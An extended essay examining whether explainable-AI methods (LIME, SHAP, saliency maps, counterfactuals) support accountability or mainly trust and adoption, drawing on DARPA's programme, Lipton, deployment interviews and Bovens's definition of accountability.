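# Does explainable AI support accountability, or only user trust and adoption?

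## What explanation methods produce and who receives them

Explainable AI is a family of methods meant to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Advocates promote it as a way to win users' trust so that they adopt a system, and also as a tool for accountability. Accountability roughly means that the makers and users of a system must answer for its decisions to someone who can impose consequences. Critics suspect that explainable AI mainly promotes trust and adoption. The dispute is hard to settle in general because an explanation may be a list of weights, a heat map, a sentence about income or a short set of rules, and its reader may be an engineer or someone who was refused a loan.

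### Opaque models and interpretable ones

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. One such function might take facts about a loan applicant and return a score. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses the term "black box" for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. Even small models can be complicated. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network (a model built from layers of simple connected units) to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. They counted 941 adjustable weights in it, and networks in practical use can have millions or far more.

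Secrecy can also keep people from understanding a model. COMPAS, a commercial score that American officials have used in bail and parole decisions, draws on more than 130 factors, but Rudin reads its documentation as describing a model that people could follow if the company published it. Publication removes only the secrecy, though, and a published model that isn't very complicated may still mean nothing to someone who has never studied statistics.

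A developer can build an inherently interpretable model, limiting its form so that people can follow the whole calculation. For example, the model might have very few terms, or guarantee that more income never lowers the score. Alternatively, the developer can keep a black-box model and add a post hoc explanation, which is an account of an output that a separate method produces afterward. Rudin argues that if the explanation matched the model's calculation everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that only approximates the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and it may not be faithful, meaning that it may misreport how the model produced its output.

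Developers usually keep black-box models for their accuracy. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) starts from the view that the most accurate models for large datasets are often too complex for even experts to interpret. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. On a project to predict electrical failures across New York City, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more by studying the results and fixing the data. This is one researcher's experience, but it spans medicine, criminal justice and finance, and a lender's data are the kind of table she describes. For images, Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains and argues only that designers can build in some interpretability without losing them.

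A rule list is about as plain as an interpretable model gets. It consists of if-then statements in a fixed order: the first rule that applies decides the case, and a default covers everyone left over. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote an algorithm called CORELS that finds the best such list for a given set of records. It minimises the share of cases that the list gets wrong plus a penalty for every rule, so that with a penalty of 0.01 a rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. On records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a three-rule model of who will be arrested again within two years:

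- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

Angelino and colleagues found rule lists like this about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data. A defendant could check the result by hand and see that employment or family plays no part in it. But *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) counts rule lists among the approximations that researchers fit over more complex models. A list used that way describes the approximation, not the model that made the decision.

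### One refused loan, explained several ways

The post hoc methods are easier to compare on a single case. Suppose a lender computes, with all amounts in thousands,

score = 40 + income − debt

and lends to anyone who reaches 60. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 scores 50, and the lender refuses. The average applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 10, and scores 80. Nothing about this formula is hard to follow. It is a black box only if the lender keeps it secret, and in that case the applicant depends on whatever explanation the lender chooses to supply.

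**Local surrogates.** A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one in the neighbourhood of one case. The most influential version is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. The procedure first redescribes the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then makes many altered copies by switching random selections of those parts off, runs the original model on every copy and records the outputs. Copies close to the original case count for more: a copy at distance D has weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how fast the weight falls away. Last, the procedure fits a linear model with only a handful of terms to the weighted results. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

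L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the mismatch between g and the original model f under the closeness weights π, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The weights of g are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduce the method with an example in which a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation shows the doctor that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. They also explained a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and found that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

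In the loan example, a surrogate fitted directly to income and debt would recover the lender's own formula, with weights +1 and −1, because that formula is linear. With a curved model, the surrogate would give the slope around this applicant and a different slope around someone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such surrogates to Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for most engineering but wrong at very large or very small scales. An expert who knows where the approximation fails can make good use of it. Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that a lay person can, because the explanation seldom comes with a statement of where it holds.

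**Shapley values.** A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it moved the output. Lundberg and Lee built their method, SHAP, on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In words: begin with no inputs known, reveal them one at a time in some order, and note how far the expected score moves as each arrives. Do this for every possible order. An input's Shapley value is the average of its movements. In symbols, for input i among n inputs,

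φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i. Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only those inputs are known. The right-hand bracket is how much i changes the expected score once S is known, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

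This example assumes that income and debt vary independently. Before either is known, the refused applicant's expected score is the average, 80. Learning that income is 30 lowers it to 60, and then learning that debt is 20 lowers it to 50. In the opposite order, the score goes from 80 to 70 to 50. In both orders, income contributes −20 and debt −10, which add up to the −30 gap between the applicant's score and the average. For a linear model like this one, Lundberg and Lee calculate each contribution directly by multiplying the input's weight by its difference from the average. This gives 1 × (30 − 50) = −20 for income and −1 × (20 − 10) = −10 for debt.

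The averaging over orders matters when inputs interact. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, and compare the result with a baseline, or comparison case, where both are 0. The product rises from 0 to 1 only when the second of the two inputs is changed, so averaging over both orders gives each input half the credit. If the first input is already 1 in the baseline, the second gets all the credit, even though the model and its prediction are the same. The loan figure of −20 also depends on the baseline, because it is the effect of this applicant's income compared with the average applicant's. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that a lender's model accepts only valid salaries, so a method cannot delete the salary and must compare it with another one, but it is unclear which one to use.

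Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values, which SHAP is based on, satisfy three conditions: the numbers sum to the model's output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes as much or more. The proof does not settle how v(S) should be defined. If low earners tend to have small debts, learning an applicant's income also changes the debt one should expect, and a calculation that takes this into account will split the −30 differently from one that does not. The number of sets also doubles with every added input. Sarpong and Commey say this generally makes exact calculation infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, so software then samples the sets or exploits the structure of particular kinds of model.

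**Saliency maps.** People usually see the attribution for an image as a heat map over its pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes this map from the gradient, the rate at which the score for a class such as "dog" changes when one pixel changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives the rates for all pixels, and the map plots their size. The maps carry information about where objects are, and Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network without any object positions.

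However, a map of where a model looked in an image does not explain why the model chose its label. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Demonstrations commonly show only the map for the correct label, which may well reassure viewers.

A raw gradient also measures something narrower than a Shapley value. For the lender's formula, it is 1 for income and −1 for debt for every applicant, so it doesn't show the two-to-one split. A related method, Integrated Gradients, recovers the split by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the case and multiplying by the difference between them. For the loan, it gives −20 and −10 again.

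A **counterfactual explanation** states what change to the inputs would have changed the decision, rather than how much each input contributed to it. In the standard illustration, from Wachter and colleagues, a lender turned down a borrower who earned £30,000 but would have approved the loan at £45,000. The applicant in the worked example needs income to be 10 higher or debt to be 10 lower, since either change brings the score to 60.

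According to the Shapley values, income lowered the applicant's score twice as much as debt did, yet a change of 10 in either one is enough to pass. The two results are consistent because the attribution measures distance from the average applicant, while the counterfactual measures distance from the pass mark. But someone who took the attribution as advice could easily spend a year trying to get a pay rise when paying off 10 of debt would have been enough.

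To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues have a computer search for a point x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output, d is the distance from the real case x, and λ rises until the output is close enough to the target. The choice of d does much of the work. They suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies. If incomes in the lender's files typically vary by 20 and debts by 5 (invented figures), a change of 10 costs 0.5 in income and 2 in debt, and the search returns the advice about income. With a cruder distance, their law-school network gave them a student's race as 0.3, in data where race could only be 0 or 1. After they forced race to a legal value, the search proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Rescaling the inputs brought the grades back into range.

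Even a sensible counterfactual may be useless if it concerns something the recipient cannot change. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several counterfactuals. They also see an advantage for the lender, which can provide them without disclosing how its model works.

### Who is asking

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that anyone who calls a system interpretable must say to whom. They distinguish six roles: creators, who build or own the system; operators, who feed it inputs and receive its outputs; executors, who make decisions based on those outputs; decision-subjects; data-subjects, whose records trained the model; and examiners. In their loan example, the counter staff are operators, the senior employees who set the lending policy are executors, and earlier borrowers are data-subjects, though they may not know it. For accountability,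 a coarser division into four roles is mostly enough. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) uses a very similar division: developers, operators, subjects and "validators" such as auditors.

The **developer** wants to know whether the system works as intended and where it fails. Attributions help answer this fairly well, because a developer can run thousands of them, knows roughly what they approximate and can change the model afterwards. The newsgroup classifier is an example of what developers can discover this way.

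A **professional user**, such as a loan officer, doctor or judge, must decide whether to rely on the output in a particular case. That decision often depends on facts the model didn't have. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, that judges must take it into account themselves, and that many may not know this. An explanation that lists the factors the model used may not alert them to the missing one.

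The **decision subject**, the person the decision is about, asks why it went this way, whether it was fair and what would change it. Wachter and colleagues say explanations should help such people understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it and show them what to change for next time. The loan counterfactual serves the third aim. It is much less clear that "10 more income" gives the applicant grounds to contest the decision, since it takes the lender's formula and pass mark as given. Heat maps may help even less. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which concerns weather and climate models, describes affected communities as unlikely to engage with attribution maps at all.

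A **regulator or court** asks whether the lender acted lawfully towards this applicant, or towards all applicants. Tomsett and colleagues observe that examiners looking into past decisions need stored outputs and explanations, or a way to reproduce them exactly, and may want to try new inputs on the system as it was at the time. This can be very demanding when a model updates continuously. Explanations of single cases also support only limited conclusions. Wachter and colleagues reason that if a counterfactual changes an applicant's race, the decision about that person depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not rule this out, because it covers only some of the inputs on which a decision depends. They prefer large-scale statistics for finding systematic bias.

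These groups overlap. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that sorting people by role treats the roles as fairly static and tends to confuse expertise with need. For example, an auditor with little training in machine learning may want the same close view of individual cases as the engineer who built the model. *GFGE* (2026) argues that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post hoc explanation (one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful) automatically satisfies the person who receives it.

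The recipients' interests also conflict, and the party with the most control over the explanation is usually the one whose conduct is in question. A lender may fear that applicants will game a score they understand too well. Tomsett and colleagues expect the system's owners to ultimately decide how much each role sees. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that someone who explains a decision to foster trust can pick, from several available explanations, the one least likely to provoke a challenge. For example, a lender could choose whether to tell a refused applicant "your income was 20 below average" or "10 less debt would have been enough" when both are true.

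## Why explainable AI was developed

Researchers had been building explanations into AI systems for about forty years, for a mixture of reasons, when the field's two best-known founding documents appeared in 2016. Trust comes first in both, which gives some support to the suspicion that explainable AI mainly serves trust and adoption. But another 2016 paper listed fairness and letting people contest decisions among the field's aims.

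### Before the field had a name

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces explainable AI back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical system with a substantial explanation component. Systems of that period drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read, so a record of the steps could be the basis of an explanation. In 1983 the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski proposed that people should be able to interpret the results of machine learning in natural language, and in the 1990s researchers began extracting readable decision trees from trained neural networks.

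Trust had become a motive by the end of the 1990s. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) cites a 1998 paper for the idea that interpretable models build trust, and Martens and colleagues cite a 1999 paper for the idea that explanations help people accept and adopt a system. Scientific discovery was a separate motive. A 2005 paper in Lipton's survey favoured interpretable models because they might give clues about causal links between bodily signals and emotional states. By 2011 the credit-scoring company FICO was citing interpretability as a reason for using a simple statistical model, and in a 2015 paper users corrected a text classifier with the help of explanations, a form of debugging.

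These are only the dates of works that later authors cited, and each idea may well be older. Still, the dates don't fit the idea that trust came first and everything else followed.

### DARPA's programme

The name "explainable AI" is usually traced to a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA's call for bids, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), attributes the problem to the success of machine learning, which worked better than the older symbolic systems but was opaque. The symbolic systems had been explainable but expensive and brittle. DARPA wanted methods that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the new systems, because being unable to explain their decisions would limit the systems' effectiveness.

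This argument is about getting the benefit of AI, so it is close to an argument for adoption. But the word "appropriately" suggests warranted trust, which rests on the system's actual reliability and would fall if the system got worse. DARPA told bidders in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that an explanation did not have to persuade the user that it was correct, only to give an understandable rationale for the decision. However, its call for bids suggested using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, and a rationalisation can easily be plausible without being faithful to that reasoning.

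DARPA intended the explanations for a narrow audience. Its two example users were an intelligence analyst, who must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue, and a test operator, who must decide how to use an autonomous system in future missions. Both are experts in their own work but not in machine learning. The programme's description includes no role for the people whose activity the analyst's algorithm flags, or for courts or regulators.

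Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a presentation to prospective bidders by the programme's manager, set out five measures of success:

- user satisfaction, meaning users' own ratings of how clear and useful an explanation is;
- the user's mental model, for instance whether the user can predict what the system will do;
- task performance, or whether the explanation improves the user's decisions;
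- appropriate future use and trust;
- correctability, meaning whether the user can identify and correct the system's errors.

Satisfaction is only one of the five measures, and the tests of prediction and performance could identify explanations that users liked but learned nothing from. However, the measure closest to accountability is the last one, correcting mistakes, which Gunning labelled "extra credit". DARPA expected correction to be beyond most techniques of the time.

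Work on DARPA's explainable AI programme began in May 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe 11 teams that built explainable systems, another that studied the psychology of explanation, and an independent evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory. The plan was to compare people who used an explainable system with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and people who used a standard system that could not explain its outputs. One would not expect this design from a programme meant only to persuade soldiers to use AI, because it could have shown that explanations made no difference.

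Accountability entered from outside. A slide of press coverage in Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, includes a headline about DARPA's mission "to make an accountable AI", but the goal on the other slides was still to understand, trust and manage. Towards the end of the programme, Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, did list policymakers and regulators among the users, and said that they need decision patterns that are defensible and that meet legal requirements. The same presentation counts 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies. Its first takeaway is that users prefer systems that explain their decisions, which is a finding about appeal. (Whether explanations lead people to trust AI when they should is a separate matter, with its own experiments.)

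### Trust in the LIME paper

Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced the local surrogate method LIME in the same year, write in their opening paragraph that people who do not trust a model or its prediction "will not use it". They mention earlier findings that explanations make people more willing to accept film recommendations. In one of their examples, a neural network labels an acoustic guitar as electric, and the explanation highlights the fretboard. They write that this kind of explanation "enhances trust in the classifier" even when the label is wrong, because it shows that the network was not behaving unreasonably.

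In their experiments, though, distrusting a bad model counts as success. In one, they deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and 10 of the students trusted it to work in the real world. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the relevant parts of each image, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The size of the effect is uncertain because no comparison group saw the pictures twice without explanations, and all the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning. But explanations that lower trust in a bad model serve DARPA's goal of helping people trust AI "appropriately".

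In a second experiment, online workers with no such training chose between the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers and a version trained on cleaned data. The latter scored lower on the original test data, at 88.6%, but higher on new web pages, at 69.0% against 57.3%. Most of the workers who saw explanations picked it, though someone relying on scores from the original test data would have rejected it.

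Later authors did not always distinguish between assessing trust and raising it. The title of Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, is meant as a real question. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines how uncertain LIME's explanations are. It cites both the LIME paper and Lipton for the claim that explanations can help "increase users' trust in the model", although Lipton had asked what anyone meant by trust.

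### Lipton's five motives

Lipton found that papers gave diverse and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting interpretable models. In each case, the score that developers optimise did not match what people care about once the model is in use. For example, a firm that uses an algorithm for hiring wants productive employees, but it also wants decisions that are ethical and lawful, and those aims are very hard to write into a formula.

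Trust is the first of the five motives, and Lipton thought it was poorly defined. If trust means confidence that a model performs well, people should trust a sufficiently accurate model without any explanation. Trust could also mean feeling at ease with a model, which may serve no further purpose. Or it could mean being comfortable handing over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. A model may be no worse than the person it replaces if it errs only where people also err, but it still needs a supervisor if it errs on cases people find easy.

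The second motive is causality. A model may reveal an association, like the one between thalidomide and birth defects, that scientists can then test. The third is transferability, or whether a model will still work when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. Those patients did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. Much of what engineers call debugging serves this third motive. The fourth is informativeness. A diagnostic system might help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, even if the doctor learns little about how the model works.

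The fifth, fair and ethical decision-making, comes closest to accountability. Courts were already using predictions of reoffending, and Lipton noted that high accuracy gives little assurance that such predictions do not discriminate by race. New European rules had also started a debate about a "right to explanation" and whether people could contest algorithmic decisions. Lipton asked how anyone could prove an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing". He answered that a useful explanation must contain claims that someone could show to be false, and that there must be a way to change the decision if they are. He published this demanding standard in the same year as LIME and the DARPA programme.

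DARPA's own researchers soon took up some of these concerns. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) say that decision-makers need to convince the executives who sign off on a system and to justify its results to shareholders and regulators. They accept that explanation involves persuasion, but only as a consequence of understanding how the AI works and what mistakes it can make. They also relay four problems identified by the computer scientist Ed Felten: an algorithm may be secret, too complex for a layperson, unreasonable in what it infers, or unjust. In the last case, people may understand how the algorithm works and still want to know how its decisions fit a legal or moral code. Mueller and colleagues suggest that explainable AI might help with complexity, but they don't suggest that it might help with the other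 three problems.

By 2025, papers on explainable AI routinely mentioned accountability in their introductions. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), for example, lists trust, accountability and ethical deployment as the challenges that make explainable AI necessary.

### What organisations use explanations for

The stated motives for developing explainable AI are weak evidence of how organisations use it. The most detailed early study of its use, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), drew on interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so, from about twenty organisations, described how their organisations had deployed explanations.

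The data scientists without tools hoped explanations would serve several purposes. Most struggled to find out why a model performed badly on certain inputs, and some wanted warnings when incoming data drifted from the training data. One company wanted explanations that would "show your work" to insurance or loan customers, and another needed them to answer complaints. In financial organisations, internal risk and legal teams had to review every model before deployment, and the data scientists hoped explanations would help show whether a model was sound.

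In practice, explanations were used more narrowly, most often by machine-learning engineers checking and debugging their own models. In five of the eight selected cases that Bhatt and colleagues list, the explanation goes to engineers, and in the other three it goes to loan officers, insurance risk analysts or content moderators. None goes to the person the model makes a decision about. One researcher said that senior staff "strongly advised and marketed" explainability, and at some organisations it had become a formality.

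The interviewees had practical reasons for keeping explanations in-house. The explanations often disagreed with experts in the field, sometimes because the model had picked up a spurious pattern. Some took too long to compute, realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and an explanation could leak private information from the training data. So organisations used explanations for debugging partly because they had judged the methods unfit for outsiders. These interviews, mostly at members of one non-profit partnership on AI, don't show what share of all companies behaved this way.

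More recent evidence is thinner than one would like, but it points in a similar direction. For *Position* (2026), a paper which argues that explainability research needs firmer foundations, researchers surveyed 34 people with direct experience of explanation methods and asked each about a recent project. The respondents could name several goals:

| Goal of the explanations | Share of respondents | Number out of 34 |
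|---|---|---|
| Understanding patterns in data | 58.8% | 20 |
| Enhancing trust | 58.8% | 20 |
| Debugging models | 52.9% | 18 |
| Complying with regulations | 8.8% | 3 |

Trust ties for first place in this survey, and respondents spoke of "enhancing" it, not "calibrating" or "assessing" it. Compliance hardly appears. The sample is small and mixes academics with practitioners, so a survey of bank compliance officers would presumably produce very different results. Compliance is also not the same as accountability, though one would expect a field devoted to accountability to mention compliance more often.

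Official commitments don't reliably change what teams do. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), a study of engineers who build news recommendation systems, describes 22 earlier interviews with mostly technical staff at the BBC. The broadcaster's policies formally called for transparency and explainability, but teams interpreted and applied them differently.

### The charge of illusory accountability

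Martens and colleagues argue that researchers' interests drive explainable AI research more than the needs of people who use AI do. Researchers typically define an input's importance, for example as the largest gradient or Shapley value, and then write an algorithm to compute it. They often don't ask what would make the explanation good for a particular recipient. Martens and colleagues say this may create an "illusion of accountability" in which the true reasons for a decision escape scrutiny.

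Martens and colleagues describe the selective explanation that Mittelstadt and colleagues also warned about. In one example, a bank tells a refused applicant that she would have been approved with a higher income, more time in her job and a smaller loan. It doesn't tell her that she would also have been approved if she had been a man. In another, the maker of a self-driving car blames a crash on the state of the road and leaves out the car's delayed braking. Someone who receives such an explanation may stop asking questions, and would then be worse off than someone who received none and kept asking.

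These invented cases show that the abuse is possible, but not how often it happens. Martens and colleagues also offer no count of research papers to support their claim about researchers' interests. They still support the field, calling explainable AI "vital" and recommending that its developers disclose the risks of their explanations to regulators in advance. They also share some of the concern with adoption, since one of the seven harms they list is that a poor explanation may put people off a useful AI system.

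The motives for developing explainable AI do not determine what its tools can do. Ribeiro and colleagues began with users who refuse to adopt a model, but their method led students to reject one. DARPA wanted to help operators manage their systems, but Turek reports that a tool from the programme also helped people detect "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has altered so that they fail when a hidden trigger appears. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than the automated detectors alone. A bank's legal team can also demand an explanation from engineers who meant to use explanations only for debugging.

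The reply is right, but it shows only that a tool may serve a purpose its makers did not intend. Somebody still has to test whether it does, and motives influence which tests people run. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) summarises six earlier schemes for evaluating explanations. Five include trust, five include satisfaction, and two include fairness or bias detection. None includes whether the recipient could use the explanation to challenge a decision. A method could therefore do well on all these measures without anyone having tested whether it helps a refused loan applicant to appeal.

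## What accountability requires and how it differs from trust

Whether an explanation helps a refused applicant hold a lender to account depends on what accountability means, and people use the word loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper about the government of the European Union, Bovens complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". People used it for transparency, fairness, efficiency and integrity, among other things. Bovens proposed defining it more narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

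### Bovens's definition, part by part

The actor is a person or an organisation. When a lender refuses everyone who scores below 60, the actor is the lender, not the scoring formula, which has no conduct to justify and cannot face consequences. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. Different forums want different information and apply different criteria. A court would ask whether the refusal was lawful, a banking inspector might ask whether the score predicts default, and a newspaper might ask why one neighbourhood gets so few loans.

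The actor must also have a duty to give its account. The duty can be informal, and Bovens includes duties that an organisation imposes on itself, such as a voluntary audit. But an actor that is free to offer any account it likes is not accountable. The account must justify the conduct as well as explain it, since a lender may correctly describe how it reached an indefensible decision. The forum must also be able to question the account. An applicant who receives a letter saying "10 less debt would have been enough", with no way to reply, can't do this.

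Scholars disagree about whether the forum must be able to punish. Bovens thinks the possibility of consequences is essential, because without it the actor is only handing over information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, officials who investigate complaints against public bodies. In many countries they cannot punish anyone but are good at securing redress. The consequences can come from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. They can also be informal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism, lost her public standing through publicity alone.

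A forum can struggle to identify the right actor, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. With an AI system, the actors might include a data supplier, the company that trained the model, the deployer that set the pass mark and the employee who signed the letter. Bovens thinks it fairest to judge each person by their own contribution. But a forum that holds the whole organisation answerable doesn't have to work out who did what, and this is probably the only practical option for an applicant who can't see how the lender works internally.

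### Telling accountability apart from its neighbours

Transparency gives people information, but it doesn't oblige anyone to examine or respond to it. Advocates of explainable AI sometimes overlook this. Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, call explainability the foundation of every part of responsible AI, including accountability. They argue that explanations make a model easier to understand, which supports accountability in sectors like finance and law. This is plausible where a court or regulator is already waiting for the information, but much less so otherwise.

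The Allegheny Family Screening Tool illustrates the gap. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses it to estimate the risk that a child is being maltreated, and call screeners use the score to help decide whether to send an investigator. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency*, a work of political theory, describes the county as unusually open. The county published much of its data and methods and sought two outside evaluations and an ethics study. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased. Some found that it reduced racial bias, while others found disparities that were smaller in practice only because screeners mistrusted the scores. Pamuk objects that county officials never defended their goals and trade-offs in a public forum that the affected families could reach. This criticism seems a little harsh, since the county invited so much scrutiny and the evaluators were a kind of forum,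 but it isn't clear that any of them could have made the county change the tool.

Responsibility is broader than accountability. Someone may be to blame for a harm that no forum ever examines, and a minister may have to answer to parliament for a junior official's mistake. Legal liability also differs from accountability, because it can impose consequences regardless of any explanation. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of strict liability, under which an American manufacturer must pay for injuries from a badly designed product however it chose the design. An injured person may well prefer this, since they can get compensation without showing that anyone was careless.

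Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on a system, so it can exist even when nobody has to answer for the system's decisions. For example, Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness, even when the verdict has enormous consequences. A common defence of this rule is that opening juries' decisions to challenge would weaken public confidence in trials. Similarly, a lender's customers might trust its score because the score is reliable, which makes their trust warranted, and still have nobody to turn to when the score is wrong about one of them.

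The reverse happened in the United Kingdom in 2020, after the pandemic led to the cancellation of A-levels, the exams English pupils take at the end of school. The government predicted grades with an algorithm that used each school's past results and how pupils ranked within the school. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. According to Pamuk, the government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages. The public could then trace the unfair pattern to those choices. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

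By then hardly anyone trusted the system, but officials still had to answer for it. Pamuk adds that the algorithm was legal, so the protesters were judging it by a political standard of fairness. It was also not a machine-learning model, so the case doesn't show that explanation methods for neural networks could have the same effect. The resignations were consequences for officials and did not in themselves give wrongly graded students the different grades they needed.

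Bovens's definition and these cases suggest five things to look for when someone claims that an explanation supports accountability:

- an identified answerable party, meaning a person or organisation with a duty to respond;
- a true account of what that party and its system did;
- a standard to judge the conduct by, such as a law, a professional norm or a publicly stated goal;
- a forum able to check the account, with the access, skill and authority to question it;
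- a remedy, meaning that someone can correct the decision or compensate for it.

The list requires two things that Bovens doesn't, a true account and a remedy. He presumably leaves out truth because he expects questioning to expose a false account. But if an explanation method produces an inaccurate explanation of a model, the lender's staff may repeat the error in good faith, and a forum that sees only the explanation can't catch it. Bovens's consequences also fall on the actor, whereas a remedy helps the person the decision harmed. An attribution or counterfactual can supply part of a true account and may help a forum check it, but institutions have to supply the rest.

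### The case for demanding explanations from AI

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, make the best-known positive case. They begin with the explanations that people owe each other. Explaining takes time, so society doesn't demand it for every decision. New doctors must explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors usually needn't, because they make fewer errors and their time is worth more. The duty to explain generally arises when three conditions hold:

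- The decision affects someone other than the person who made it.
- Knowing about an error would be useful, for example because a victim could get compensation or because future decisions could improve.
- There is some reason to suspect an error. A surgeon might have postponed an operation because of the phase of the moon, two nearly identical applicants might have received different answers, or company directors might stand to gain from their own decision.

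These conditions come in degrees. After a serious injury, people may demand an explanation on fairly weak evidence of a mistake.

In American courts, a claimant must generally show an injury that the court can redress, and must usually offer some evidence of wrongdoing before the other side has to explain itself. In most discrimination cases, this means evidence of intentional bias, but in employment, housing and criminal jury selection, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to make the decision-maker explain. An explanation in court therefore tends to come partway through a dispute, after someone has found other grounds for suspicion, whereas a lender may send a list of factors to every applicant it refuses.

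Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that a legally useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. Answering these questions doesn't require tracing the model's internal calculations. To answer the second, for example, an examiner can change only an applicant's race in the input and see whether the decision changes.

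They also describe how to check an explanation. Treat it as a local surrogate e for the model f near the case x. The explanation passes if

e(x′) = f(x′) for x itself and for every x′ close to x.

For example, if a lender tells an applicant that income decided the application, a modest rise in income should change the model's output as the explanation implies. A regulator could measure how often explanations pass this test and require a minimum rate, perhaps only in certain kinds of case. The test gives "true account" a precise meaning, but only for cases close to x.

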